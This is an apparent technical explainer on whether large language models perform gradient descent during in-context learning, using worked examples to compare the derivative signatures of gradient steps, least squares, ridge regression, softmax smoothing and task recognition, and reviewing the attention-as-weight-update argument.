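# Meta-gradients as a probe of in-context learning in large language models

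## In-context learning and what "meta-gradient" means

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to get better at a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term along with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example in the prompt and 71.2% with several.

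A prompt for a classification task might look like this:

```
Sentence: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: positive.
Sentence: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: negative.
Sentence: The cast deserved a better script. Sentiment:
```

The two finished lines are demonstrations, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$. The last line is the query, and the model must supply its label. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) gave a GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters such prompts, with up to 32 demonstrations. On SST-2, a two-way sentiment task, its accuracy rose from 70.5% without demonstrations to 92.7% with them. On AG News, a news topic task, it rose from 46.3% to 79.2%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team picked the set of demonstrations that did best on the same validation data.

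More capable models are more accurate without demonstrations and have less to gain from them. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (Woo, Shin and Hwang, 2026) reports that demonstrations raise Gemma-2-27B's average accuracy on 12 classification tasks from 82.2% to 87.9%. Most of that gain comes from a few tasks. Accuracy rises from 39.6% to 55.3% on SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment, but falls by half a point on SST-2. Demonstrations can also lower accuracy substantially. In the same experiments, the small Llama-3.2-3B fell from 66.9% to 50.7% at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports a drop from 52.7% to 28.8% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, even though all the demonstrations were correct. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) finds that proprietary models benefit less than open ones, and attributes this to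 stronger prior knowledge, which reduces a model's need for examples.

Still, examples in the prompt usually improve a model's answers, which is puzzling because its weights stay the same. Ordinary machine learning improves answers by using examples to change the weights. Here only the input text changes, so the improvement must arise during the forward pass, the single sweep of computation from input to output. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task at that point or recognises one it has seen in training.

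Some explanations take the likeness to training literally. The gradient-descent hypothesis holds that the forward pass performs gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, on the demonstrations. *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the popular version, in which GPT updates its activations (the intermediate numbers of a forward pass) with each layer, much as a training program updates weights with each step. If true, this would make GPT an accidental "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that runs an optimisation of its own. The post describes two papers on the idea as disappointing.

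Researchers brought meta-gradients into this debate as a possible way to detect the hidden learning. But people use the term for different things, some of which are not gradients.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of real numbers. Embeddings let us take derivatives of the output with respect to the input, because we can change the embedding of a word like "funny" by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes, which we can't do with the word itself.

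The embeddings then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. In the attention layer, three weight matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn the representation at each position into a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. (The query vector exists at every position and is a different thing from the query at the end of the prompt.) The match between the current position's query vector and an earlier position's key determines how much of the earlier position's value comes across. With softmax attention the output is

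$$\sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(k_j \cdot q/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is a fixed scaling number. The shares $a_i$ are positive and sum to one, so a position can gain influence only at the expense of others. Linear attention drops the exponential and the normalisation:

$$\sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\, v_i .$$

In linear attention, each position adds its contribution independently of the others, and for fixed keys and values the sum is a matrix multiplied by $q$. Theorists like this form because it gives attention to the demonstrations the same algebraic form as a change of weights. Models use softmax attention in practice, as *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) notes, so a result about linear attention needs a further argument before it applies to them.

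However, linear attention is no longer used only to simplify theory. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) lists hybrid models with linear attention among the model families in use in 2026. In its experiment, applying gradient steps while models processed a document cut the loss of softmax models by 5–20%, but that of the hybrids by under 1%. The paper attributes the difference to the running state of a linear-attention layer, which it says already performs the adaptation. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment used one recipe for every architecture, and a recipe poorly suited to the hybrids could also produce a small gain.

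### Gradients, Jacobians and Hessians

Training needs a loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists how fast the loss changes as each weight in $\theta$ changes. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step the other way, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta).$$

Programs compute the gradient by back-propagation, which works backwards through the network from the loss. Fine-tuning means taking more of these steps on one task after general training. Brown and colleagues say it typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, whereas GPT-3's prompt could fit 10 to 100.

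An input gradient is the first derivative of the model's output with respect to part of its prompt, with the weights frozen. When the output is a vector, its first derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of a single number. Each diagonal entry measures how the slope in one variable changes with that variable. The off-diagonal entries, called mixed derivatives, measure how the slope in one variable changes with another.

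A model with a single weight is enough to show how second derivatives enter into learning. Suppose the model predicts $\theta x$, starts at $\theta = 0$, and takes one gradient step with learning rate $\alpha = 0.1$ on the example $x_1 = 2$, $y_1 = 4$, using the loss $\tfrac12(\theta x_1 - y_1)^2$. The gradient is $(\theta x_1 - y_1)x_1 = -8$, so the new weight is 0.8, and the prediction for a new input of 3 is 2.4. If the label had been 5, the gradient would have been −10, the new weight 1.0 and the prediction 3.0. Increasing the label by 1 therefore increases the prediction after the learning step by 0.6.

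That 0.6 is a meta-gradient, the derivative of a result obtained after learning with respect to something that shaped the learning. The learning step contains the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight, so finding how the step responds to the label requires differentiating again, this time with respect to the label. This second derivative is $-x_1 = -2$. By the chain rule, multiplying it by $-\alpha$ and the new input gives $(-2)(-0.1)(3) = 0.6$.

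### Inner and outer loops

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, puts one learning process inside another. An inner loop learns a particular task from a few examples, and an outer loop improves the learner over many tasks. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, built both loops out of gradient descent. Their method, MAML, looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which a step or a few steps on a new task will give good results. The inner loop computes $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$ on a handful of examples. The outer loop measures the loss of $\theta'$ on further examples of the same task and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it. For one inner step the outer gradient is

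$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}(\theta') = (I - \alpha H)\,\nabla_{\theta'} L_{\text{test}}(\theta'),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss at the starting weights. Finn and colleagues call this "a gradient through a gradient". Their program never writes out the full Hessian, which would be enormous; an additional backward pass yields the product of the Hessian with a vector, and that is all the formula needs. They also tried leaving the second derivatives out, as if $H$ were zero, and the results were nearly as good. So a learner can be trained well for fast adaptation while nobody computes a second derivative.

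When the outer loop adjusts something other than the starting point, the meta-gradient includes a mixed second derivative as well as the Hessian. *Optimization Encoders* (2026) derives both terms for networks that represent a signal such as an image. The inner loop adjusts a short code $z$ for each image, and the outer loop adjusts the decoder weights $\theta$ that turn codes into images. Each inner step depends on the previous code, which introduces the Hessian with respect to $z$, and on the decoder, which introduces a derivative taken once with respect to $z$ and once with respect to $\theta$. First-order training drops both terms.

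Brown and colleagues applied this vocabulary to language models. They describe pre-training as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop, which runs within the forward pass and involves no gradient updates. Developers train the model by gradient descent, but that doesn't show that the inner loop also uses it. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of how neural networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, points out that a learned inner algorithm may differ from the algorithm that produced it in its learning rate, how it updates or its built-in preferences.

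### What people mean by "meta-gradient"

Taken literally, "meta-gradient" covers far more than MAML. Let $z$ be any choice that goes into training, such as the weight given to each training example or an optimiser setting. The training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ turns $z$ into a trained model $\mathcal{A}(z)$, and a measurement $\phi$ turns the model into a number, such as its test loss. The meta-gradient is $\nabla_z\,\phi(\mathcal{A}(z))$, the derivative of that number with respect to $z$, taken through every training step. For a long time this was practical only for a few steps or small networks. Engstrom and colleagues (2025) compute it through real training runs, on models of up to 2 billion parameters, and use it to improve the training set-up by gradient descent. Influence functions are an older, related method that needs less computation. They use a Hessian to estimate how the result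 would change if one training example had more weight, without going back through the training run.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses meta-gradients in the literal sense to learn how much weight to give each training example. The examples are used to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would prefer them. The training data were 155,577 human preference judgements of mixed quality, and the target was a small trusted set of mathematics, science and coding judgements. The learned weights reduced the loss on unseen target data to 0.578, which is 15% below ordinary training, while the best method that discarded low-scoring examples reached 0.619. Differentiating through only a few training steps at a time did significantly worse, so the longer derivative was worth the extra computation. Claims about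 which training examples helped or hurt a model rely on this literal sense of "meta-gradient". In all of this work, training changes the model's weights, and the meta-gradient is computed through those changes.

Dai and colleagues use "meta-gradient" in a different sense. They write the demonstrations' contribution to linear attention as a weight update, in which the demonstration tokens' value vectors, $W_V x'_i$, take the place of the error signals in gradient descent. They call these vectors meta-gradients "by analogy" with error signals. The term "attention meta-gradient" distinguishes this sense from the other. Dai and colleagues note that in-context learning produces its meta-gradients by forward computation, while fine-tuning gets "real gradients" from back-propagation. An error signal depends on how far an output is from its target, but a value vector is defined as a fixed matrix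 times a token's representation, without reference to a target. The value vectors in some layer of a trained model might still carry errors, but one would have to measure them to find out.

The best-known slogans rest on the attention meta-gradient: that GPT is a "meta-optimizer", that it produces meta-gradients from the demonstrations and applies them to itself, and that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. The wording has spread without its qualifier. A survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, describes an optimiser that produces meta-gradients from the examples through forward computation. A reader who knows the word from MAML could easily think someone had found second derivatives inside GPT.

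Other similar-sounding claims do not require a meta-gradient. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that, for the transformer blocks it analyses, adding context to a prompt has exactly the same effect on the output as a certain small change to the MLP weights. This weight update is implicit, and the paper states that the hardware never performs it. The equivalence describes how the context affects the output but does not establish which algorithm, if any, the model runs on the demonstrations.

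The remaining candidate is a mixed derivative of the model's output with respect to its prompt. With the weights frozen, let $f(x_q, D)$ be the model's answer to the query $x_q$ after the demonstrations $D$. For fixed $D$, $f$ is a function from queries to answers, called the implicit model. The mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_q\,\partial x_i$ measures how the slope of the implicit model changes when one demonstration, $x_i$, changes slightly. For text, the derivatives are taken with respect to embeddings. This is a true second derivative, but it involves no loss or training step.

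The mixed derivative is literally a meta-gradient only if the forward pass contains an inner learner. Differentiating the answer with respect to a demonstration then means differentiating through that learner's update, even though nobody explicitly programmed the learning process. The derivative exists even without an inner learner, because any smooth function of two inputs has mixed derivatives. A claim that second-order measurements reveal gradient descent inside a language model must therefore rest on this derivative, and needs more evidence than a nonzero value.

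Some Hessians in the literature on in-context learning do not bear on the question. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) estimates the trace of a Hessian by adding random noise. It finds a lower trace for the demonstrations its method selects, which it takes as a sign that they will work well for other queries. Because a trace sums only the diagonal entries, it contains no mixed derivatives and cannot measure how a demonstration changes the model's response to a query. The paper leaves the role of Hessians in understanding in-context learning to later work.

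A second-order probe would support the gradient-descent hypothesis only if a frozen model's mixed derivatives matched those that gradient descent on the same demonstrations would produce, in sign, relative size and dependence on the labels. A model that only looks up similar examples, or recognises a familiar task, would also have to give a different pattern.

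## What second derivatives should look like if a model learns from its prompt

A task small enough to solve by hand shows how these patterns differ. The first demonstration has input $x_1=(1,0)$ and label $y_1=2$, the second has $x_2=(1,1)$ and $y_2=3$, and the query is $x=(1,2)$. The only rule of the form $w\cdot x$ that fits both demonstrations exactly has weights $w=(2,1)$, which give an answer of 4 for the query. Other reasonable ways of using the demonstrations give different answers and different derivatives.

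### Three derivatives of the answer

The model's answer is a function $f(D,x)$ of the demonstrations $D$ and the query $x$. With $D$ fixed, it becomes a function of $x$ alone, called the implicit model, whose slope is $\partial f/\partial x$. If the implicit model is linear, $f=w\cdot x$, the slope is the weight vector $w$, so an input gradient recovers weights that the network may never store explicitly. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) use this derivative to examine small transformers trained on regression.

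The derivative $\partial f/\partial y_i$ measures how much the answer changes for each unit added to the label $y_i$. The mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x\,\partial y_i$ measures how much the slope $\partial f/\partial x$ changes for each unit added to that label. It is a vector with one entry for each coordinate of the query $x$. If the implicit model is linear, the dot product of this vector with any query equals $\partial f/\partial y_i$ at that query, so one mixed derivative describes the label's effect on the answer to every query.

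Suppose the model does exactly what one step of gradient descent would do. A linear model starts with weights of zero and takes a step of size $\alpha=1$ on the loss

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2 ,\qquad N=2.$$

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, use the same loss. The step produces the weights

$$w'=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i=\tfrac12\big[2\,(1,0)+3\,(1,1)\big]=(2.5,\,1.5),$$

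and the answer $2.5+2(1.5)=5.5$, which overshoots. Adding 1 to label $y_i$ adds $\frac{\alpha}{N}x_i$ to the weights, so the mixed derivatives are $(0.5,0)$ for the first label and $(0.5,0.5)$ for the second. Their dot products with the query give pulls of 0.5 and 1.5.

A hidden learner might not start from zero. As von Oswald and colleagues point out, the starting weights of a learner inside a transformer are not directly accessible. For the label derivatives this turns out not to matter. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, write out one step from arbitrary starting weights $w_0$. In the notation used here, with the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels stacked in a vector $y$, it is

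$$w'=\Big(I-\frac{\alpha}{N}X^\top X\Big)w_0+\frac{\alpha}{N}X^\top y .$$

The labels appear only in the second term and $w_0$ only in the first. Two learners with different starting weights therefore give different answers but have the same mixed derivatives with respect to the labels.

One can also differentiate with respect to a demonstration's input, and here the result does depend on the starting weights. If these are zero, $\partial^2 f/\partial x\,\partial x_i$ is $\frac{\alpha}{N}y_i$ times the identity matrix, so its size is proportional to the label. Increasing the first coordinate of $x_1$ raises the first weight at a rate of 1. An exact fit would lower that weight at a rate of 2, because a larger input needs a smaller weight to produce the same label.

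### When a prompt gradient is a meta-gradient

The same reasoning applies to learners that are not linear. Let $g(\theta,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, let $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D)$ be the weights after one step of fine-tuning on the demonstrations, and let $\ell$ be the loss on the query after this step. The demonstrations affect $\ell$ only through $\theta'$, so by the chain rule

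$$\frac{d\ell}{dD}=-\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial D\,\partial\theta}\;\nabla_{\theta'}\ell .$$

This is a meta-gradient in the literal sense, and its middle factor is a mixed second derivative of the training loss.

Now suppose in-context learning has exactly the same effect as that step, so that $f(D,x)=g(\theta'(D),x)$ for all demonstrations near $D$. Two functions that are equal throughout a neighbourhood have equal derivatives there, and so

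$$\nabla_D\,\ell\big(f(D,x)\big)=-\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial D\,\partial\theta}\;\nabla_{\theta'}\,\ell\big(g(\theta',x)\big).$$

The left side is an ordinary first-order gradient, which takes one backward pass through the frozen model, from the query loss to the demonstration embeddings. The right side requires differentiating through a training step. If the gradient-descent hypothesis holds in this strict form, the two sides must be equal. This equality is a deduction from the hypothesis, not an experimental result.

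If the correct answer in the worked example is 4, the answer of 5.5 is 1.5 too high. When the query loss is half the squared error, its gradient with respect to each label is 1.5 times that label's pull on the answer, which gives 0.75 and 2.25 for the two labels. Differentiating through the training step gives the same numbers.

Loss gradients alone can mislead, however. A model that answered 4 would have no error, so both of its loss gradients would be zero however strongly the labels pulled. It is safer to compare derivatives of the answer, for which the hypothesis predicts

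$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y_i}=-\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x\,\partial\theta'}\;\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial y_i}.$$

The strength of this test depends on which learner is hypothesized. If in-context learning is supposed to match fine-tuning of the language model's own weights, $\theta$ is known and a researcher can compute both sides. If the learner is a smaller model that exists only in the activations, the researcher must estimate its weights, loss and step size, and each free choice makes agreement easier to get.

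The two sides of the equality correspond to two existing methods for compressing a dataset. Wang and colleagues use the right side. They treat the training images as adjustable and differentiate the loss on real data with respect to them, through the training steps. A digit classifier with a fixed starting point reached 94% accuracy when trained on ten synthetic images made this way, compared with 99% when trained on the full set of 60,000. *In-Context Data Distillation with TabPFN* (Ma, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) uses the left side. TabPFN is a transformer that classifies rows of a table after reading the training rows in its prompt. Ma and colleagues back-propagate directly to those rows because they consider TabPFN's forward pass "conceptually similar to the whole training process" of an ordinary model. TabPFN's median accuracy on 48 datasets was 90.2% with 1,000 optimised rows, compared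 with 84.4% with 1,000 random rows.

The improvement shows that gradients through a prompt can point to better demonstrations. It isn't evidence for the equality, because following a gradient can improve any smooth function of the prompt, whether or not the function involves learning. Ma and colleagues substitute one gradient for the other without checking whether the two gradients agree.

Some models are designed with an inner training step. *ViT³* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the attention layers of an image classifier with small networks trained on the keys and values of each image. The outer training loop differentiates through this inner step, and the gradient reaching the value matrix $W_V$ is multiplied by the mixed second derivative of the inner loss, taken once with respect to the prediction and once with respect to the target. For absolute error this derivative is zero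 almost everywhere, and that loss gave the lowest accuracy of the five tested, 76.5%, compared with 79.2% for squared error.

A hidden learner can use its demonstrations and still have no meta-gradient with respect to the labels. This happens with absolute error, whose gradient depends only on whether the prediction is too high or too low, so a small change to a label does not change the update. In the worked example, one gradient step on the average absolute error, starting from zero weights, gives weights $(1,0.5)$ and the answer 2. The demonstrations have changed the model, but a small change to either label would not change the answer.

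### From one step to a complete fit

We would expect a good learner to take more than one step. A second step on the example gives weights $(1.75,1)$ and the answer 3.75, and the first label's pull falls from 0.5 to 0. The pull is about −0.70 after eight steps and −0.95 after sixteen, and it approaches −1. Describing the learner as gradient descent therefore doesn't determine even the sign of this derivative unless we also specify the number and size of the steps.

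The limit is the least-squares solution, the weights that minimise the squared error. Here, the weights $w=(y_1,\;y_2-y_1)=(2,1)$ fit both demonstrations exactly. The mixed derivatives are $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, and the pulls on the query are −1 and 2. The first pull is negative because the query lies beyond the second demonstration, so raising the first label flattens the line through the demonstrations and lowers it at the query.

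A general formula covers learners trained to convergence. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, differentiate the condition that the loss gradient is zero at the end of training. The response of the predictions to the training labels is then

$$J=-G\,H^{-1}C,$$

where $G$ contains the gradients of the predictions with respect to the weights, $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss, and $C$ contains its mixed derivatives with respect to weights and labels. After a single step, the weights respond to the labels by $-\alpha C$. At convergence they respond by $-H^{-1}C$. The inverse Hessian has replaced the step size, and this one change turns $(0.5,0)$ into $(1,-1)$.

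Geertsema and Geertsema checked the formula by retraining networks with altered labels. It accounted for at least 99% of the variation in how the predictions changed on three datasets with up to a million training examples, and 92% on a digit classifier. So the training side of such a comparison can be computed for fully trained networks, at least modest ones like these. It is harder to compute when training stops partway. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, found that differentiating through standard training routines often gives infinite or otherwise useless values, and they had to modify the routines to make them smooth.

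A label's pull differs from a demonstration's influence, which is the effect of the demonstration's weight in the loss. Geertsema and Geertsema prove that for squared error, the influence equals the label's pull multiplied by the example's residual, the gap between its label and the fitted value. In the worked example, the least-squares fit has zero residuals, so both demonstrations have zero influence even though their pulls are −1 and 2. *DETAIL* (2024) applies influence functions to demonstrations in a prompt, treating in-context learning as an internal optimiser. A near-zero score from such a method can mean that the learner fits a demonstration well, even when its label affects the prediction.

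### Ridge regression, smoothing and familiar tasks

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights:

$$w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

The mixed derivatives of ridge regression are $(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x_i$. With $\lambda=1$, the answer in the example is 3 and the mixed derivatives are $(0.4,-0.2)$ and $(0.2,0.4)$. As $\lambda$ grows, the derivatives approach $x_i/\lambda$, which is what a single small gradient step would give. As $\lambda$ shrinks, they approach those of least squares. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) note in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that ridge regression is also the Bayesian answer when the true weights come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and the labels contain Gaussian noise. Evidence for ridge regression is therefore also evidence for one kind of Bayesian inference.

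Kernel smoothing fits no weights at all. It answers with an average of the labels, giving more weight to demonstrations that resemble the query. Softmax attention does this when its values are the labels:

$$f=\sum_i a_i y_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot x}},\qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y_i}=a_i\Big(x_i-\sum_j a_jx_j\Big).$$

In the example, the scores $x_i\cdot x$ are 1 and 3, the weights are 0.119 and 0.881, and the answer is about 2.88. The mixed derivatives are about $(0,-0.105)$ and $(0,0.105)$, but they change with the query, and at $x=(1,0)$ they are $(0,-0.25)$ and $(0,0.25)$. The weights always sum to 1, so the mixed derivatives of all the labels sum to zero. The weights are also never negative, so the answer always stays within the range of the labels, here 2 to 3.

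*In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) shows that, in the setting it analyses, training a softmax attention layer on many tasks amounts to learning how widely to average the labels of neighbouring examples. It contrasts this with linear attention, which outputs $\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top M x$ for some learned matrix $M$. Both outputs are weighted sums of the labels, but rescaling $M$ in linear attention leaves the relative weights unchanged, so the layer cannot learn to concentrate on closer neighbours by rescaling.

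A model might also recognise the task instead of fitting it. Suppose it knows a finite list of weight vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$ from training. It can judge how well each one explains the demonstrations and average their predictions according to those probabilities. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, give the formula for equally common tasks and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$:

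$$f=\sum_m p_m\,w^{(m)}\!\cdot x,\qquad p_m\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(m)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

Differentiating this gives a mixed derivative of $Vx_i/\sigma^2$, where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the weight vectors under the probabilities $p_m$. The labels affect the answer only to the extent that the probability is spread over more than one task. Suppose the known tasks are $(2,1)$ and $(3,1)$ and $\sigma^2=1$. The first fits the demonstrations better and has probability 0.73. The answer is then 4.27, and both mixed derivatives are $(0.197,0)$.

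Transformers can behave like either this mechanism or ridge regression, depending on their training tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on up to about 64 regression tasks behaved like the formula above, while one trained on a large enough variety of tasks behaved like ridge regression and could solve tasks it had never seen.

### The table of signatures

For the worked example, the five calculations compare as follows.

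| Mechanism | Answer | Pulls of $y_1$ and $y_2$ | Mixed derivative, $y_1$ | Mixed derivative, $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step from zero | 5.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Least squares | 4 | −1, 2 | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda=1$ | 3 | 0, 1 | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Softmax smoothing | 2.88 | 0.12, 0.88 | (0, −0.105) | (0, 0.105) |
| Choice between two known tasks | 4.27 | 0.20, 0.20 | (0.197, 0) | (0.197, 0) |

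The derivatives' exact values depend on settings such as the step size, which a researcher would not know in advance, so how the derivatives vary from prompt to prompt is a more reliable guide. The next table adds the second derivative between two labels, $\partial^2 f/\partial y_i\,\partial y_j$, which measures how much one label's effect on $f$ depends on the other label's value.

| Mechanism | Mixed derivative with label $y_i$ | Changes with the query? | Changes with the other demonstrations' inputs? | Second derivative between two labels |
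|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step from zero | $\frac{\alpha}{N}x_i$ | No | No | Zero |
| Ridge regression | $(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x_i$ | No | Yes | Zero |
| Softmax smoothing | $a_i(x_i-\sum_j a_jx_j)$ | Yes | Yes | Zero |
| Choice among known tasks | $Vx_i/\sigma^2$ | No | Yes | Generally not zero |

The first three mechanisms multiply the labels by numbers that depend only on the inputs, so changing one label doesn't change another's effect on the prediction. When a model chooses among known tasks, each label shifts the tasks' probabilities, which determine how much the other labels matter. In the two-task example, the second derivative between labels is about 0.09, but it would be exactly zero if the two tasks were equally probable, and close to zero once the demonstrations had made one task nearly certain. A second derivative of zero on a single prompt therefore doesn't rule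 this mechanism out.

A nonzero value does not rule out gradient descent either. The zero in the table holds for a linear learner with squared error. A neural network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights, so even a single gradient step produces some interaction between labels, proportional to $\alpha^2$. Anyone comparing a language model with its own fine-tuned version should therefore calculate the interaction that fine-tuning would produce instead of assuming it is zero.

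Changing the other demonstration's input, $x_2$, distinguishes a single gradient step from ridge regression. When $x_2$ goes from $(1,1)$ to $(1,2)$, the first label's mixed derivative stays at $(0.5,0)$ for one gradient step but changes from $(1,-1)$ to $(1,-0.5)$ for least squares. Several gradient steps would also change the derivative, because every step after the first corrects errors that depend on all the demonstrations.

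### What derivatives cannot identify

Derivatives can miss a real dependence. At the query $(1,10)$, the softmax smoother puts 99.995% of its weight on the second demonstration. Both of its mixed derivatives are smaller than 0.0001, as they would be for a model that ignores how inputs relate to the query. Yet moving $x_2$ from $(1,1)$ to $(1,-1)$ changes the answer from 3 to 2. The derivatives miss this change because they measure only local behavior, and the softmax is nearly flat around the original prompt.

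This problem occurs in real language models. *AtP* (2024), a paper on locating the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, compares gradient estimates with the effects of replacing activations. The estimates miss many real effects, especially those of keys and queries. To fix this, the paper recomputes the attention weights after the replacement and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two forward passes.

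Redundancy can also hide a dependence. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient with respect to an attention score can be near zero while the gradient with respect to the resulting attention weight is large. This happens when the positions receiving attention have similar effects on the output, so shifting attention between them barely changes it. If both labels in the worked example were 3, the smoother would output 3 for every query and its slope would be zero everywhere, although changing either label would still change the output. Classification prompts often contain several demonstrations with the same label, so this could easily happen in practice.

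False matches are also possible. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking the step, and some matrices make one step look like a different method. In the example, multiplying by the inverse Hessian turns a single step into exact least squares. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) constructs a linear transformer that approximates such an inverse over several layers. To make its prediction, the transformer multiplies the query by the approximate inverse and then by $X^\top y$. The prediction therefore has the same form as one preconditioned gradient step, although most of the layers are used to invert a matrix.

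If the matrix is completely free, linear attention can match even a smoother's mixed derivatives. Its own mixed derivatives are $M^\top x_i$, and with two demonstrations some $M$ always reproduces the smoother's values at the query $(1,2)$. The same $M$ fails at $(1,0)$, where the smoother's derivatives are more than twice as large. A researcher who fits a new matrix for every prompt and query will therefore always find agreement. Agreement is informative when the researcher fixes the matrix, or the rule that produces it from the demonstrations, beforehand and then tests it on new prompts.

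Smoothing and gradient descent can also compute the same function, or nearly the same one. If the softmax scores are multiplied by a small number $c$, the smoother's mixed derivatives approach $\frac{c}{N}(x_i-\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the average input. One gradient step on inputs with their average subtracted has the same derivatives. Without the softmax, the match is exact. Von Oswald and colleagues observe that a gradient step from zero gives a sum of labels weighted by $x_i\cdot x$, which is a form of kernel smoothing. They consider the smoothing description too limited for deeper networks, where later layers can keep correcting the remaining error, but for a single step both descriptions refer to the same function.

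If two procedures compute the same function, their derivatives of every order agree on every prompt. For example, Akyürek and colleagues describe a way to compute ridge regression by updating a matrix inverse one demonstration at a time. Gradient descent on the ridge loss, run to convergence, reaches the same weights, so no derivative of the final answer could distinguish the two methods. After comparing predictions and input gradients in their own experiments, von Oswald and colleagues caution that "the underlying algorithms could still be different" and go on to examine the trained weights.

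## The theory that attention acts as a weight update

Some researchers argue from the network's equations instead of measuring derivatives. They start from an identity that goes back to a 1964 paper by Aizerman and colleagues. A linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same output as a layer that keeps its original weights and attends to its training examples. Dai and colleagues use this identity in reverse, interpreting attention to examples as a weight update. This interpretation gives the attention meta-gradient.

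### From a trained layer to attention

Take a linear layer with starting weights $W_0$ and train it on inputs $x'_1,\dots,x'_n$. Back-propagation builds the change in the weights from one term per input:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i e_i\,x_i'^{\top}.$$

The error signal $e_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on $x'_i$, multiplied by minus the learning rate. Each term is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one. For a new input $x$, the trained layer outputs

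$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,x=W_0x+\sum_i e_i\,(x'_i\cdot x).$$

The sum on the right is linear attention, with the error signals as values, the old inputs as keys and the new input as the query. In the worked example of the previous section, the error signals for one gradient step from zero weights are 1 and 1.5. The products $x_i\cdot x$ are 1 and 3, so the sum is $1+4.5=5.5$, the same answer as with the trained weights $(2.5,1.5)$.

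Now start from attention. Let the columns of $X'$ represent the demonstration tokens, and let the columns of $X$ represent the query's own tokens. For a query vector $q$, an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer) outputs

$$W_V[X';X]\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K[X';X])^{\top}q}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here Dai and colleagues drop the softmax and the scaling factor $\sqrt d$, "for ease of qualitative analysis". Everything after this step is about linear attention. The output now splits into a part from the query's tokens and a part from the demonstrations:

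$$W_VX(W_KX)^{\top}q+W_VX'(W_KX')^{\top}q=(W_{\text{ZSL}}+\Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q .$$

The first matrix, $W_{\text{ZSL}}=W_VX(W_KX)^{\top}$, gives the output for a "zero-shot" prompt, one without demonstrations. The second is

$$\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}=\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^{\top}.$$

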